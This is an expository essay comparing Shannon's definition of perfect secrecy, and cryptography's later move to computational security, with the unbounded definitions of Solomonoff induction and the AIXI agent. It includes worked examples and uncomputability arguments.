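# AIXI and other unbounded agent models compared with Shannon's perfect secrecy

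## What perfect secrecy, Solomonoff induction and AIXI define

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave cryptography an exact definition of secrecy that holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Meeting it was impractical for general use, and decades later a definition that considers only attackers with realistic computers replaced it for most purposes. Artificial intelligence also has exact definitions of an ideal predictor (Solomonoff induction) and an ideal agent (AIXI), but no computer can run either. The question is how closely the two cases match and, in particular, whether a definition of agency, and of alignment, is within reach for machines with limited computing power and what it would have to contain.

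Alignment means, roughly, that a machine's behaviour serves the aims its designers or users intended. A definition is unbounded if it ignores limits on computing power or requires more than any computer can do. A bounded successor to such a definition does for limited machines what the original does for unlimited ones, with guarantees that follow from stated assumptions. Cryptographers found one for Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy. Whether AIXI can have one depends a good deal on what exactly it defines and how it falls short of a practical recipe.

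### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

A cipher turns a message into a ciphertext using a key, a piece of information that only the sender and receiver share. Shannon developed his theory of ciphers in a classified memorandum of September 1945 and published it in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. In his theory, the attacker sees the ciphertext and knows the method but not the key. The attacker also has some expectations about the message beforehand, for example that a telegram from a weather ship probably reports the weather.

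Write $P(M=m)$ for the probability the attacker assigns to message $m$ before intercepting anything (the prior), and $P(M=m \mid C=c)$ for the probability after seeing ciphertext $c$ (the posterior). A cipher has perfect secrecy if

$$P(M=m \mid C=c) = P(M=m)$$

for every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$ that can occur. The attacker's computer appears nowhere in this condition. The posterior is what someone would believe after drawing every possible inference from the ciphertext, so if it equals the prior there is nothing left for extra computing power to find.

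The one-time pad satisfies the condition, and a two-bit example shows why. The message is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The sender and receiver share a two-bit key, which they made beforehand by tossing a fair coin twice. The sender compares the message and the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ (the XOR operation). Message 01 under key 11 becomes 10, and the receiver applies the same key to 10 to get 01 back.

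Suppose the attacker intercepts 10. If the message was 00, the key must have been 10. If it was 01, the key was 11; if 10, the key was 00; if 11, the key was 01. Each message fits exactly one key, and each key had probability 1/4, so $P(C=10 \mid M=m) = 1/4$ whichever message was sent. The overall probability of seeing 10 is an average of four numbers that all equal 1/4, so it is 1/4 too. Bayes' rule then gives

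$$P(M=m \mid C=10) = \frac{\tfrac14 \cdot P(M=m)}{\tfrac14} = P(M=m).$$

The same calculation works for the other three ciphertexts and for any prior. An attacker who was 70% sure the message was 00 before seeing the ciphertext is still 70% sure afterward. Trying all the keys doesn't help, because the four keys produce each of the four messages once, and the attacker already had that list.

If the two parties instead toss the coin only once and use the same bit on both positions, the key is either 00 or 11. An attacker who intercepts 10 can try both keys and find that the message was 10 or 01. If all four messages were equally likely at the start, each of these two has gone from probability 1/4 to 1/2, and the other two have dropped to zero. The ciphertext reveals whether the two bits of the message differ, because the key flips both bits or neither.

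A cipher that encrypts a long message with a 128-bit key fails the definition in the same way, although the attacker would need to try up to $2^{128}$ keys, which is beyond anybody's computers. Perfect secrecy does not distinguish between that attacker and the one who needs two trials. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon's paper proved that every theoretically unbreakable cipher must meet the same requirements as the one-time pad, including a key as long as the message.

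### Programs as hypotheses

Shannon's condition has to hold for any prior the attacker might have, and it doesn't specify what a sensible prior would be. The usual Bayesian view of reasoning, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, also leaves the prior open, since it requires only coherent degrees of belief and proper updating on evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, proposed a prior intended to serve for every problem. He treated computer programs as the hypotheses and favoured the short ones.

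The measure of shortness is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a list of the results, because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be compressed by more than ten bits.

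*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), compares Shannon's measure of information, entropy, with Kolmogorov complexity. Entropy is defined for a source that emits messages with certain probabilities, and it measures the best average description length for that source's output. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an individual string, without specifying a source.

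A probability distribution $\mu$ also has a complexity $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The distribution for a fair coin has a very short program, although its typical outputs do not. A simple hypothesis can therefore include noise, which matters for prediction.

All these lengths depend on the programming language, formally a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run every program. Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a fixed-size interpreter translates one language into the other. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) points out that this constant can be large.

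### The Solomonoff mixture and its error bound

The task is to predict a sequence of bits that arrives one at a time. Before each bit the predictor states a probability for 1 and a probability for 0. Let $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ be the hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string $x$, and let $w_i$ be their starting weights. The mixture is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

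and its probability for the next bit $b$ after $x$ is the ratio $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. In Solomonoff induction the hypotheses cover everything computable, and the weight of $\mu_i$ is about $2^{-K(\mu_i)}$. A hypothesis that takes ten bits more to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

This example of Solomonoff induction uses three hypotheses. The first is that every bit is 1, the second that the pattern 110 repeats forever, and the third that the bits come from a fair coin. Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as if their shortest programs were one, two and two bits long (real ones would be longer). After each bit, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The bits that arrive are 1, 1, 0, 1. After the first bit, the products are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8, so the new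 weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

| Seen so far | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of "110 repeats" | Weight of "fair coin" | Mixture's probability for the bit that came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 (a 1) |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.929 (a 1) |
| 11 | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.346 (a 0) |
| 110 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.944 (a 1) |
| 1101 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.059 | |

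The mixture makes one bad prediction, at the third bit, which proves the simplest hypothesis false. After that, "110 repeats" has most of the weight, and the fair coin's weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

A predictor's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, added up over the sequence. Since $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, which is about $K(\mu_i)$. In the example, the mixture gave the sequence 1101 a probability of 17/64, a loss of 1.91 bits. The hypothesis "110 repeats" has a loss of zero and a weight of 1/4, so the bound allows the mixture an excess of 2 bits. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds for each possible sequence,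 with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

The second step does assume a source. Let the bits really come from some computable distribution $\mu$, and average over the sequences $\mu$ produces. At each step the mixture's average excess loss is the relative entropy between the true probabilities for the next bit and the predicted ones, and a standard inequality puts that at no less than twice the squared difference between them (when one takes natural logarithms). The total excess is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so

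$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) \;\approx\; 0.35\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. In the three-hypothesis example the squared errors over the four bits come to 0.45, and the bound for a two-bit hypothesis is 0.69. The sum on the left runs over an unlimited future and the right-hand side doesn't grow with time. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the predicted probability can be off by a tenth or more only about 35,000 times on average, ever.

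For a deterministic sequence, Leike bounds the total number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that generates the sequence. He cautions that this bound depends on the choice of universal machine, so no guarantee for a finite stretch of time holds for all machines. He also notes that, although the errors are few, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function would, so nobody can compute in advance how long it will take to get close to 1.

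The argument depends most on the assumption that the source is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. One reply is to rely only on the first step, the log-loss bound, which compares prediction methods and assumes nothing about nature. Whatever the sequence is, the mixture does about as well as any computable predictor. This claim is weaker and easier to defend, but it has its own problem, because the mixture is not itself a computable predictor.

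Solomonoff also gave his idea a more compact form, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous. It goes straight to programs and skips the distributions. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out, the prior probability of a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. This is the chance that the machine will print something starting with $x$ if one feeds it coin tosses as its program. Counting every output that begins with $x$, and not only $x$ itself, is what makes prediction possible, because the programs that go on to print a 1 and those that go on to print a 0 are both in the sum. The two forms agree in substance: Leike describes $M$ as a Bayesian mixture over a class slightly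 wider than the computable distributions. The wider class lets in programs that may print a few bits and then fall silent for ever. The price is that $M$ reserves some probability for the sequence simply stopping.

### AIXI

Solomonoff induction makes predictions that have no effect on what comes next. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares it to someone forecasting the movements of the planets, or the stock market if that person isn't rich enough to move it. A chess player's moves, however, affect what the player sees next. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist and later Legg's doctoral supervisor, extended the theory to cases like this by combining it with sequential decision theory.

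The setting is a loop. At step $i$ the agent takes an action $a_i$, and the environment, which is a program or a probability distribution, answers with an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$, a number. In the tic-tac-toe example of *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the agent knew the environment, the best plan would follow from the Bellman equations, the standard equations for choosing actions with the future in mind. The main idea, as Hutter states it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is to put a generalised Solomonoff mixture into those equations where the unknown true environment would go. Written out in full, the action at step $k$ is

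$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs $q$, each a possible environment, and includes only those that output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Steps 1 to $k-1$ are the history, what the agent has done and seen, and steps $k$ to $m$ are one imagined future. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, which excludes any program that contradicts the history and gives each remaining program weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

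The square bracket is the total reward along the imagined future, up to the horizon $m$, the last step whose reward counts. To its left, maximum and sum alternate, one pair for each step still to come. At step $m$, the agent would take the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it would average over what the environment might show it, given that it will then respond as well as possible, and so on back to the present. The weights in the formula don't add up to one, which is harmless because rescaling them all by the same factor leaves the best action unchanged.

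A small example shows the effect of the alternation. Suppose two programs are consistent with the history, with weights 1/2 and 1/4, which rescale to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent can go left, for a reward of 0.5 per step in both environments, or right, for a reward of 0 per step in the first environment and 1 in the second. With one step remaining, going left is worth 0.5 and going right 0.33, so AIXI goes left. With three steps remaining, going left throughout is worth 1.5. Going right first reveals which environment the agent is in. In the first, the agent then switches to left and collects 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1; in the second, it keeps going right and collects 3. The expected total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 1.67, so AIXI goes right.

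AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, makes the general point that AIXI explores when the information is likely to increase its reward within the horizon, and stops when it is sure enough. With two steps to go in the same example, left and right are both worth 1. Such a tie doesn't affect the reward, but it does affect whether the action can be computed.

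Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. It need not get the highest reward in any one environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an environment's weight as the sum of $2^{-K(i)}$ over every machine $i$, in a standard list of machines, that generates it. The choice of universal machine changes Solomonoff induction's total prediction loss by at most a constant, but it can make AIXI perform far worse.

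Turning the optimality statement around gives a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter measure, which scores any agent $\pi$ by its expected reward $V_\mu^\pi$ in every computable environment $\mu$, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

AIXI has the highest score by construction.

### Why no machine can run them

Legg writes in his abstract that the theory has "not quite" solved artificial intelligence, because it assumes infinite computing resources. This understates the difficulty a little. No machine of finite size running for a finite time is enough, and the reasons differ somewhat between definitions.

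Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the simplest case, and no program can compute it. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would need only the code for $K$, a loop and the number one million. If that came to less than a million bits, it would have printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the code for $K$ were too long for this, replacing one million with a large enough number would give the same contradiction.

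For Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg gives an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. Given any computable predictor $p$, we can build a sequence by running $p$ at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which $p$ gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because $p$ is, and $p$ never does better than a coin toss on it. So no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. The three-hypothesis mixture above is an example. Its first prediction favours 1, so the first bit is 0, which rules out both "all ones" and "110 repeats". Only the fair coin remains, so every later prediction is one half and we can choose 0 each time. The resulting sequence is 0000…, one of the simplest possible, but the mixture has no "all zeros" hypothesis. Every computable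 mixture leaves out some computable sequence in this way.

The same problem affects the claim that the mixture does as well as any computable predictor. If "any predictor" means any predictor one could actually use, the mixture is not one of them. Sterkenburg reads Solomonoff's and Levin's wider class, which includes programs that stop producing output, as an attempt to avoid this argument, and he judges that the attempt fails.

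Leike proves that AIXI cannot be computed either, whichever universal machine one picks. Suppose some program computes AIXI's every action. Then one can write an environment that includes a copy of this program. It gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and reward 1 at every step from the first deviation on. This environment is computable, so the mixture gives it some positive weight $w$. AIXI does what the copy does, so it gets reward 0 at every step. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the policy it is following, so AIXI's expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually falls below $w$. But the environment has predicted every reward correctly, so it has lost no weight, and it alone makes the expected future reward of deviating at least $w$. The best action is therefore to deviate. AIXI always takes the best action, so it deviates, which contradicts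 the assumption that the program computes its every action.

The Legg-Hutter measure has the same problem because each of its weights contains a $K$, and Genewein and colleagues accept that neither the measure nor the agent is computable.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated. A quantity $f(x)$ is computable in the limit if some program, given $x$ and a number $k$, returns an estimate that converges to $f(x)$ as $k$ grows. Leike compares this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but there's no way to know whether it has.

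The halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish, is the standard example of a problem that can be solved in the limit but not computed. A procedure can run the program, answer "no" while it is still running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but the procedure never makes a "no" certain. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ can be approximated in a similar way, by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The estimate then approaches the true value from below.

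The probability of the next bit is harder to approximate. It is a ratio of two such numbers, whose estimates only rise, but the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike shows that no method approaches this probability only from above or only from below. AIXI is harder still. Leike's results, in words, are as follows.

| What one wants | How far a machine can get |
| --- | --- |
| Solomonoff's $M(x)$ | Not computable; estimates can approach it from below |
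| $M$'s probability for the next bits | Computable in the limit, with estimates that may rise and fall |
| A nearly optimal action in a known, computable environment | Computable |
| An exactly optimal action in a known, computable environment | Computable in the limit |
| A nearly optimal AIXI (within any fixed margin) | Computable in the limit; for some universal machines, as hard as the halting problem |
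| AIXI exactly | Computable in the limit only for a machine that can already consult an oracle for the halting problem |

The rows on known environments assume that the discounting of later rewards is computable and that the environment never stops producing percepts. They help to separate two sources of difficulty. One is ties, where two actions have exactly the same value, as left and right did with two steps to go. Either action is then optimal, but establishing that two numbers are exactly equal is harder than telling which of two unequal numbers is larger, because estimates that agree to fifty decimal places may differ in the fifty-first. An agent that only has to come within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and in a known environment that makes its action fully computable. When the universal mixture replaces the known environment, allowing the same margin only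 brings AIXI down to the limit-computable level, and the remaining difficulty comes from the mixture itself.

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) classed AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm, because it is computable only in the limit. In 2016 his student Leike concluded that exact AIXI is by default not computable even in the limit, and that only nearly optimal versions are. The evidence for the claim about exact AIXI is somewhat thinner than Leike's abstract suggests. His proof that ties can push a problem beyond the limit-computable level concerns an agent in one specially built environment, and for AIXI itself his summary lists a weaker lower bound, the level of the halting problem. The result for nearly optimal versions is solid, and it is the one that matters for approximation. Leike holds that any ideal of a perfect agent must be computable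 in the limit, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything above that level, and nearly optimal AIXI meets this requirement.

Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared, describe AIXI as the "perfect rolling sphere" of agent theory, after the frictionless objects in physics exercises. Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy is also idealized, since it allows for an attacker who can try every key, but real systems can meet it exactly. Two people with a coin and a sheet of paper can do so for a two-bit message, and two laptops with a shared file of random bits can do so for a feature film, provided the bits are uniform, stay secret and are never reused. Nobody has to build the attacker's unlimited computer, and the sender only has to add the random bits to the message. In Hutter's theory, the agent itself is the unlimited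 computer. No machine can compute AIXI's actions, and although a program's choices can eventually settle within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its output doesn't show when they have.

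## How cryptography replaced perfect secrecy with a computational definition

In the film example, the two laptops already share a file of random bits as long as the film. Somebody had to get that file from one to the other in secret, and the next film needs a new one. Shannon's theory implies that any cipher that meets his condition exactly has this problem. The definition that replaced his in practice allows short keys but gives a weaker guarantee, and it specifies exactly how much weaker.

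### The key-length theorem

A cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. To see why, suppose a cipher has fewer keys than messages, and that each message has some chance of being sent. Take any ciphertext $c$ that can occur and decrypt it with every key in turn. The receiver has to be able to recover the message, so each key turns $c$ into at most one message. Because there are fewer keys than messages, at least one message $m^*$ never appears on the resulting list. The attacker now knows that the sender did not send $m^*$, so

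$$P(M=m^* \mid C=c) = 0 \quad\text{although}\quad P(M=m^*) > 0,$$

and Shannon's condition fails. There are $2^n$ messages of $n$ bits, so the cipher needs $2^n$ keys, and keys of a fixed length must then have at least $n$ bits.

Tolerating a small chance of failure barely helps a cipher with short keys against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a cipher uses a 128-bit key to encrypt a 138-bit message, and the attacker knows that the message is one of two, both picked at random. The attacker can decrypt the ciphertext with every key and list the results. The real message is on the list, and the other is there with probability at most $2^{128}/2^{138}$, or 1 in 1,024. The attacker can therefore tell which message was sent more than 99.9% of the time. A cipher with short keys can only be secret from attackers who can't try every key.

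### Practical secrecy

In the last part of *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon turned from perfect secrecy to what he called practical secrecy. He measured it by the average work, for instance in man-hours, that an attacker needs to find the key from a given amount of ciphertext. A cipher can still be useful when the ciphertext has only one possible solution, if finding that solution takes long enough.

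Shannon measured a cipher's practical security by the work needed to find its key. That work depends on the best possible attack, and nobody knows whether a better attack exists than the ones already found. Shannon suggested that a designer could either study the general methods of codebreaking and make a cipher that resists all of them, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving another problem already known to take a lot of work, such as a large and complicated system of simultaneous equations. Modern cryptography is based on the second suggestion, but in 1949 there was no theory of which problems take a lot of work. The measure also ignored how much an attacker could learn without finding the key.

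### Diffie and Hellman

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, made limits on the attacker's computation a standard assumption in cryptography. They call a system unconditionally secure if no amount of computation can break it, and computationally secure if unlimited computation would break it but the attack needs too much computation to be practical. Their example of unconditional security is the three-letter cryptogram XMD, made by replacing each letter of an English word with another. It could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of computation can determine which. A computationally secure ciphertext usually contains enough information to determine the message uniquely, so the message stays secret only because extracting it takes too much computation.

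Diffie and Hellman considered one-time pads too expensive for most uses and wanted proofs of security for systems with a few hundred bits of key. They also proposed public-key systems, which Shannon's definition rules out. In a public-key system, each user publishes an encryption key and keeps a different, secret key for decryption. Two strangers can then write to each other without first exchanging anything in secret. In a network of 1,000 users, this means that 499,500 pairs don't have to arrange a key.

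No public-key system can have perfect secrecy, even for a one-bit message. The attacker knows the public key, so with unlimited computation they can list every ciphertext that encrypting a 0 could produce. The receiver must be able to tell 0 from 1, so no ciphertext on that list can come from a 1. The attacker can then read the message by checking whether its ciphertext is on the list. Diffie and Hellman therefore required only that computing the secret key from the public key be infeasible, taking for example $10^{100}$ instructions.

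Diffie and Hellman also sorted attacks by what the attacker has, assuming in every case that the attacker knows the encryption method. In the weakest kind, the attacker has only ciphertext and general knowledge, such as how often the letter e occurs in English. In the next, the attacker also has some messages with their ciphertexts, as when a company encrypts a press release and later publishes it. In the strongest, the attacker chooses messages and sees them encrypted, as when someone submits a proposal to a competitor who encrypts it and forwards it to headquarters. Diffie and Hellman recommended testing ciphers against the stronger attacks, partly because this makes weak ciphers easier to rule out.

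### What an attacker must not learn

Much of the early work on public keys started from one-way functions. A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute, but an efficient algorithm given $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. A trapdoor function is a one-way function with a secret that makes it easy to invert. It looks like a ready-made public-key cipher, since the sender computes $f(\text{message})$ and only the holder of the secret can invert it.

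Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, objected to this approach. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gives two reasons. A function that is hard to invert on random inputs might be easy to invert on English sentences, which are a tiny and very regular subset of all inputs. A function can also be hard to invert even though its output reveals part of the input.

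Raising a number $g$ to a secret power $x$ and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$ is a standard candidate for a one-way function. With $g=2$ and $p=11$, the exponents 1 to 10 give 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. An attacker who sees 9 can raise it to the power $(p-1)/2 = 5$ and get remainder 1, which shows that the exponent was even (it was 6). For 7 the remainder is 10, or −1, so the exponent was odd. With a 300-digit prime, this test takes a couple of thousand multiplications, but nobody knows a practical way to find the whole exponent. A cipher that put the message in the exponent would therefore hide the message as a whole but always reveal its last bit. Such leaks were a practical worry. The mathematician Richard Lipton had found a similar one in a scheme for playing poker over the telephone, where one bit about a hidden card can spoil the game.

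Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, had already stated the aim that someone with the algorithm and the ciphertext should obtain no information about the message. The 1984 version defines this precisely as semantic security. Let $f$ be any function of the message, such as its last bit, whether it mentions a gale, or the message itself, and let $p$ be the probability of the most likely value of $f$. An attacker who has seen nothing can guess $f$ correctly with probability $p$ by always choosing that value. The system is semantically secure if no attacker with limited resources who sees the public key and the ciphertext can guess $f$ correctly with probability noticeably above $p$. For example, if 70% of a weather ship's messages report a gale, an attacker can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "gale", and if the system is semantically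 secure, studying the ciphertext will not noticeably improve that rate.

The security parameter $k$ measures the size of the key. A "limited" attacker may use any amount of computation that grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$, such as $k^3$ or $k^{20}$. The attacker does not do "noticeably" better than $p$ if its edge over $p$ is negligible, which means that the edge eventually falls below $1/k^c$ for every fixed $c$. Polynomials suit this definition because repeating an efficient attack polynomially many times is still efficient, and a negligible edge multiplied by that many repetitions is still negligible.

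Goldwasser and Micali describe semantic security as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's definition, in which a computationally limited attacker's probabilities are the same before and after interception. This wording is a little loose. The Bayesian posterior probabilities do change, usually to certainty, because the ciphertext determines the message. But the success rate of any guess the attacker can feasibly compute changes only negligibly. Cryptography had to restate the protected property in terms of guessing before it could limit the attacker's computing power.

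### Two messages and one guess

Semantic security is a natural definition, but it is awkward to check because it covers every function of the message and every distribution of messages. Goldwasser and Micali also gave an easier test, now called indistinguishability. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, and has to say which message was encrypted. The system passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing.

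A public-key cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext, so encryption has to be random. In Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme, the receiver publishes a number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and a number $y$ that is not the remainder of any square on division by $n$. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $x$ and transmits the remainder of $x^2$ on division by $n$. To send a 1, the sender transmits the remainder of $y x^2$ instead. With the toy values $n = 77$ and $y = 6$ and a random $x = 5$, a 0 becomes 25 and a 1 becomes 73. The receiver knows the factor 7 and divides the ciphertext by it. Dividing 25 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square, so the bit was 0. Dividing 73 by 7 leaves 3, which is not the remainder of any square (the only nonzero ones are 1, 2 and 4), so the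 bit was 1. No one knows an efficient way to tell the two cases apart without the factors, if $n$ is large and $y$ is chosen so that a quick standard test doesn't distinguish it from a square.

The two definitions are equivalent. In one direction, suppose an attacker can tell encryptions of $m_0$ and $m_1$ apart. Let the sender choose between these two messages with equal probability, and let $f(m_0) = 0$ and $f(m_1) = 1$. The blind guess of $f$ is right half the time and the attacker does better, so the system isn't semantically secure.

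In the other direction, suppose an attacker who sees an encryption of a message $m$ guesses $f(m)$ with probability well above $p$. If the attacker instead receives an encryption of a fixed message $\mu$ unrelated to $m$, the guesses cannot depend on $m$, so they match $f(m)$ with probability at most $p$. An observer can use this difference in the attacker's success rate to tell encryptions of $m$ from encryptions of $\mu$. Goldwasser and Micali proved this direction, which is the harder of the two. In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (1987), Micali, Rackoff and Sloan showed that both definitions are equivalent to a third, which Andrew Yao had based on information theory and compression. Three quite different attempts to define secrecy led to the same condition, which is fairly good evidence that the condition is the right one.

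### A million-bit pad from a 128-bit seed

A private-key example shows the whole construction with less number theory. The sender and receiver share 128 random bits, the seed $s$. They want to encrypt a message of a million bits. A pseudorandom generator $G$ is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random. The sender computes the million-bit string $G(s)$ and combines it with the message by XOR, as with a one-time pad:

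$$c = m \oplus G(s).$$

The receiver computes the same $G(s)$ and recovers $m$.

A generator that repeats the seed about 7,800 times would be useless, because a test can compare the first 128 bits with the next 128. These always match in the generator's output, but they match in a random string with probability $2^{-128}$. A good generator has to pass every test that anyone could carry out, including those nobody has thought of.

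Shannon's condition fails badly because there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible messages and only $2^{128}$ seeds, so any ciphertext rules out all but a vanishing fraction of the messages. An attacker who knows the message is either $m_0$ or $m_1$ can compute $c \oplus m_0$ and check whether any seed produces it. If none does, the message was $m_1$. This check identifies the message with certainty unless $m_0 \oplus m_1$ equals the XOR of two of the generator's outputs. But there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ seeds, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would take around eleven trillion years.

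To show that the cipher is computationally secret, we need to rule out faster attacks as well, and for that there is a reduction. Suppose some attacker $A$ picks $m_0$ and $m_1$, sees an encryption of one of them chosen by a coin toss, and names the right one with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$. We can use $A$ as a component in a test for randomness. The test receives a million-bit string $z$ and does the following:

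1. It runs $A$ to get the two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$.
2. It tosses a coin $b$ and gives $A$ the string $m_b \oplus z$ as if it were a ciphertext.
3. It answers "pseudorandom" if $A$ names the right message and "random" if not.

If $z$ is truly random, $A$ sees a one-time pad, and by perfect secrecy it is right with probability exactly $\tfrac12$. If $z$ is $G(s)$ for a random seed, $A$ sees the real cipher and is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$. So the test outputs "pseudorandom" more often for the generator's output than for random strings, with a gap of $\delta$ between the two probabilities. For example, an attacker who is right 51% of the time gives a test with a gap of one percentage point. The test takes as long as $A$ plus about a million simple operations. If no test that fast has a gap above $\varepsilon$, no attacker as fast as $A$ has an edge above $\varepsilon$.

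The proof still uses perfect secrecy. It needs a case in which we know the attacker's chances exactly, and the one-time pad provides it. The rest of the proof shows that a computationally limited attacker can't tell the real cipher from the one-time pad.

The tolerated edge can't be zero. An attacker can try $2^{80}$ seeds, a large but conceivable amount of computing, and will hit the right one with probability $2^{-48}$. If the attacker tosses a coin whenever the search fails, the edge is about $2^{-49}$ for any choice of $G$. A sensible claim for this cipher is therefore something like "no attacker with $2^{80}$ steps has an edge above $2^{-40}$". Goldwasser and Micali's definition covers only what happens as $k$ grows, so it gives no such guarantee for a particular key length. They noticed part of the problem. If a guarantee holds only for keys longer than some length that depends on the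 attacker's algorithm, a user who has to publish a key today doesn't know how long to make it, since the attacker can pick the algorithm afterwards. They therefore modeled attackers as circuits, which may have a different design for each key length.

### What nobody has proved

The reduction shows that the cipher is as secure as the generator, but no one has proved that any generator is secure. Whether some seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because one can run $G$ on a proposed seed and compare the output. If every problem in NP had an efficient solution, no generator would be secure, and neither would any cipher whose keys are much shorter than its messages.

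Goldwasser and Micali remarked that complexity theory had not proved that even one natural NP-complete problem takes more than linear time. Goldberg and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that it is still unknown whether problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on typical inputs, and whether that hardness is of a kind that supports cryptography. A cipher needs hardness on typical inputs because its keys are chosen at random, so a problem with a few hard instances and many easy ones is unsuitable.

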